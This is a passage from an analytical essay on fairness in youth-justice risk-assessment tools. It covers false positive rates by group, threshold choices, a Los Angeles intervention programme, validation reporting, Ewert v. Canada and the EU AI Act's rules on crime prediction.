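That calculation leaves out the effects of confinement after release. Confinement raised adult imprisonment in Chicago but seems to have lowered reoffending in Washington State. The result also changes for prolific offenders. If someone would commit ten offences in a year, a six-week stay would prevent about one of them and do more good than harm. Most youth tools estimate whether someone will reoffend, so they don't distinguish a boy who will offend once from one who will offend ten times.

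### Better information or a different forecast

A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes overall, but the available improvements are small. In the review of machine learning on youth records, the best model had an AUC of 0.75. If the example tool's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.75 and its threshold stayed at 40%, it would flag 223 of B's non-reoffenders instead of 261. A's FPR would stay at 20%, and the improvement would instead be in the number of reoffenders caught, which would rise from 147 to 174.

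Tools can also be more accurate if they account for sex, since women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a rule that used sex could detain fewer people, especially women, with the same benefit to public safety. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it makes the estimates more accurate. The court ruled only on due process and left open whether the practice violates equal protection. Accounting for sex would probably also help girls in places where they score nearly as high as boys but reoffend less.

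It could have the opposite effect if applied to race. In Florida, it would raise the scores of Black young people, even if policing caused part of the difference in rearrests.

Developers can remove items that measure how closely the police watch someone. The designers of the Oregon detention tool chose their items with this kind of problem in mind. But removing too many items can be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants, so it judges everyone by postcode alone. If people in the same area default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. Similarly, a youth tool with only a few crude items could overrate the risk of a boy who has a stable home and no previous violence but scores the same on those items as higher-risk boys.

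Another option is to change the outcome that the tool predicts. Developers sometimes train tools to predict arrest for violence instead of any arrest, because they think violent arrests depend less on where the police patrol. In Singapore, 10.3% of young people under supervision reoffended violently. With that base rate, an AUC of 0.70 and a 40% threshold, a tool would flag only about 5 young people in 1,000, and about half of those flags would be wrong.

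That large reduction in false positives depends on keeping the same threshold, which an agency worried about violence is unlikely to do. If the agency thinks that missing a violent offence is ten times as bad as a wrong placement, the formula gives a threshold of 9%. The tool would then flag 73 of the 103 violent reoffenders and 383 of the 897 others. Narrowing the forecast to violence reduces over-intervention only if the agency does not greatly lower its threshold in response.

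### Changing what a high score leads to

An agency can reduce the damage without changing anybody's score. Suppose a law allowed placement only for the fifth of young people with the most serious current offences, and that seriousness was unrelated to risk, which is roughly what Florida's figures suggest. In the example, the number of non-reoffenders eligible for placement because of a high score would fall from 397 to about 79. The false positive rates would not change, so a report on the tool alone would not show the improvement. The court would also place fewer reoffenders, about 99 instead of 496.

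The opposite approach is to use a high score to offer help. In the programme that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, a unit of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to reduce repeated arrests for minor offences, often of people facing difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or mental illness. Its staff can prepare a plan that replaces ordinary sentencing with social services. These plans take too long to prepare after an arrest, so the unit wanted to know in advance who was likely to be arrested again.

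The researchers trained models on the office's records of nearly 2.5 million cases from 1995 to 2017. As of January 2017, about 416,000 people had more than one previous case or jail booking, and only 4.4% of them had another within six months. Among the 150 people the model ranked at highest risk, about as many as the staff could handle, 109 (73%) had another case or booking in that time. On records from the following six months, which the researchers did not have when they built the model, the figure was 104 of 150 (69%).

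A false positive in this programme takes up some staff time but does little other damage, because nobody acts on a plan unless the person has a new case. The people who lose out are those who come back with a new case and have no plan. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compared hit rates across racial groups, meaning the share of people who came back who were among the 150 selected. They found that the 150 included too few Hispanic people relative to the number who came back. All the hit rates were below 1% because the programme was tiny compared with the need.

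The office had several ways to correct this by adjusting each group's threshold. It could prepare 218 plans instead of 150, enough to bring every group up to the highest hit rate. Or it could keep to 150 and choose different people, in which case about 106 of them would come back instead of 109. The drop was small because many people just below the top 150 had nearly the same risk as those just inside it. The office could also set higher hit rates for groups whose members came back more often, in the hope of narrowing the difference between groups over time.

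The programme serves people with misdemeanour cases, and the results show who would get a plan, not whether the plans work. Rodolfa and colleagues say that the office should test its assumption that the plans help and watch for stigma. They also think their approach suits programmes that offer a benefit and would be less suitable elsewhere. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom they cite, argues for restraint in using predictions anywhere in criminal justice, particularly to justify punishment.

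If a young person's high score led to an offer of support, such as family therapy, group A rather than group B would have the stronger complaint, because at the 40% threshold the tool in the example misses 54% of A's reoffenders and 24% of B's. Lowering the threshold to 25% would reduce the misses to 20% and 5%, but the tool would then flag 54% of A's non-reoffenders and 81% of B's.

Offering support to young people who may not need it is acceptable only if the offer does them no harm, and research on low-risk people in intensive programmes gives reason for caution. Voluntary counselling is unlikely to hurt a boy who would have stayed out of trouble, but compulsory group sessions, drug tests and extra probation conditions might. A service that imposes such requirements under the name of "support" should count its false positives as carefully as a court does.

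### What a validation report should publish

Studies of youth tools usually publish too little data to calculate a false positive rate for each group. The Canadian SAVRY study was an exception because it reported how many young people in each group had each combination of rating and outcome.

A report should give the following for each group, and for boys and girls within each group where numbers allow:

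- the number of young people at each score or in each band, and how many of them reoffended, from which readers can calculate the FPR, the FNR, the PPV and calibration
- the cutoffs, and whether they differ by sex or any other characteristic
- the definition of reoffending and the length of the follow-up, with violent and other offences shown separately
- the margin of error for each rate
- what officials did with young people in each band, including overrides and time spent in custody during the follow-up
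- how many eligible young people had no assessment

The number at each score matters because band totals can hide a double standard. In the example, the high-risk label is right 52% of the time in group A and 57% of the time in group B. An agency could equalize these figures and report perfect predictive parity by lowering B's threshold to 30%. But B's FPR would then be 71%, and young people in B would get the label at a lower risk than those in A. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar warning about tools that report only low, medium or high risk.

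Agencies will need several years of data for small groups. Detecting a ten-point gap in FPR takes about 300 non-reoffenders, which means assessing about 440 young people in a group with a base rate of 32%. Agencies also need to repeat the check over time. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy and fairness can both get worse as laws and social conditions change.

### Ewert v. Canada

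Few laws require these measures. The leading case on testing tools by group is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people and that no research confirmed they were valid for Indigenous people.

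Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. By seven votes to two, the court held that test results count as information and that the service had broken this duty. The service had long known of concerns that the tools were culturally biased and could feasibly have researched them, but it did nothing and kept using the tools. The two dissenting judges thought that the duty covered only facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, and that the service only had to record test scores correctly.

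Ewert lost his constitutional claims. The court found no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher conditions for them. The ruling therefore concerns a failure to check for bias. It interprets a statute about federal prisons, so it does not directly bind the probation services that use the SAVRY with young people, though it gives the young people's lawyers an obvious argument.

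How much the duty to check a tool helps depends on what the check measures. Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) reports that another instrument, which helps set a prisoner's security level, still has predictive validity for Indigenous men. That finding answers the kind of question the court raised, but it does not rule out a higher false positive rate for Indigenous men.

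### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of crime prediction and regulates others. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 42*, the aim is to judge people on what they have done, not on predictions from facts such as nationality or place of residence.

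The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Most youth tools are used after an arrest or a conviction, so the ban would not normally apply to them. It probably would not apply to models like the Catalan ones, which combined nationality with a young person's criminal record, even though foreign status was among their strongest predictors. A separate EU directive prohibits law enforcement from profiling people on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, in ways that discriminate.

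Systems outside the ban count as high-risk and must meet requirements that include human oversight. *Law Enforcement*, the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act Service Desk, gives the example of a system that scores detained youth suspects on their likelihood of reoffending. The authorities then consider the score alongside other information. The guidance also lists systems used by probation officers, prisons and criminal courts.

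These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the EU published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the delay in writing technical standards as one reason. By then only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

The Act covers AI systems, so it probably excludes checklists that an officer completes and adds up by hand, which is how the YLS/CMI and the SAVRY are ordinarily used. These tools are far more common in youth justice than machine learning. The Act also sets no limit on false positive rates or on how much they can differ between groups.

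Authorities can act under other laws in the meantime. The Dutch justice ministry told the country's probation service to change or stop using OxRec, an algorithm the service ran about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation had found that OxRec misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The error rate does not show how many people OxRec rated too high or which groups they came from.
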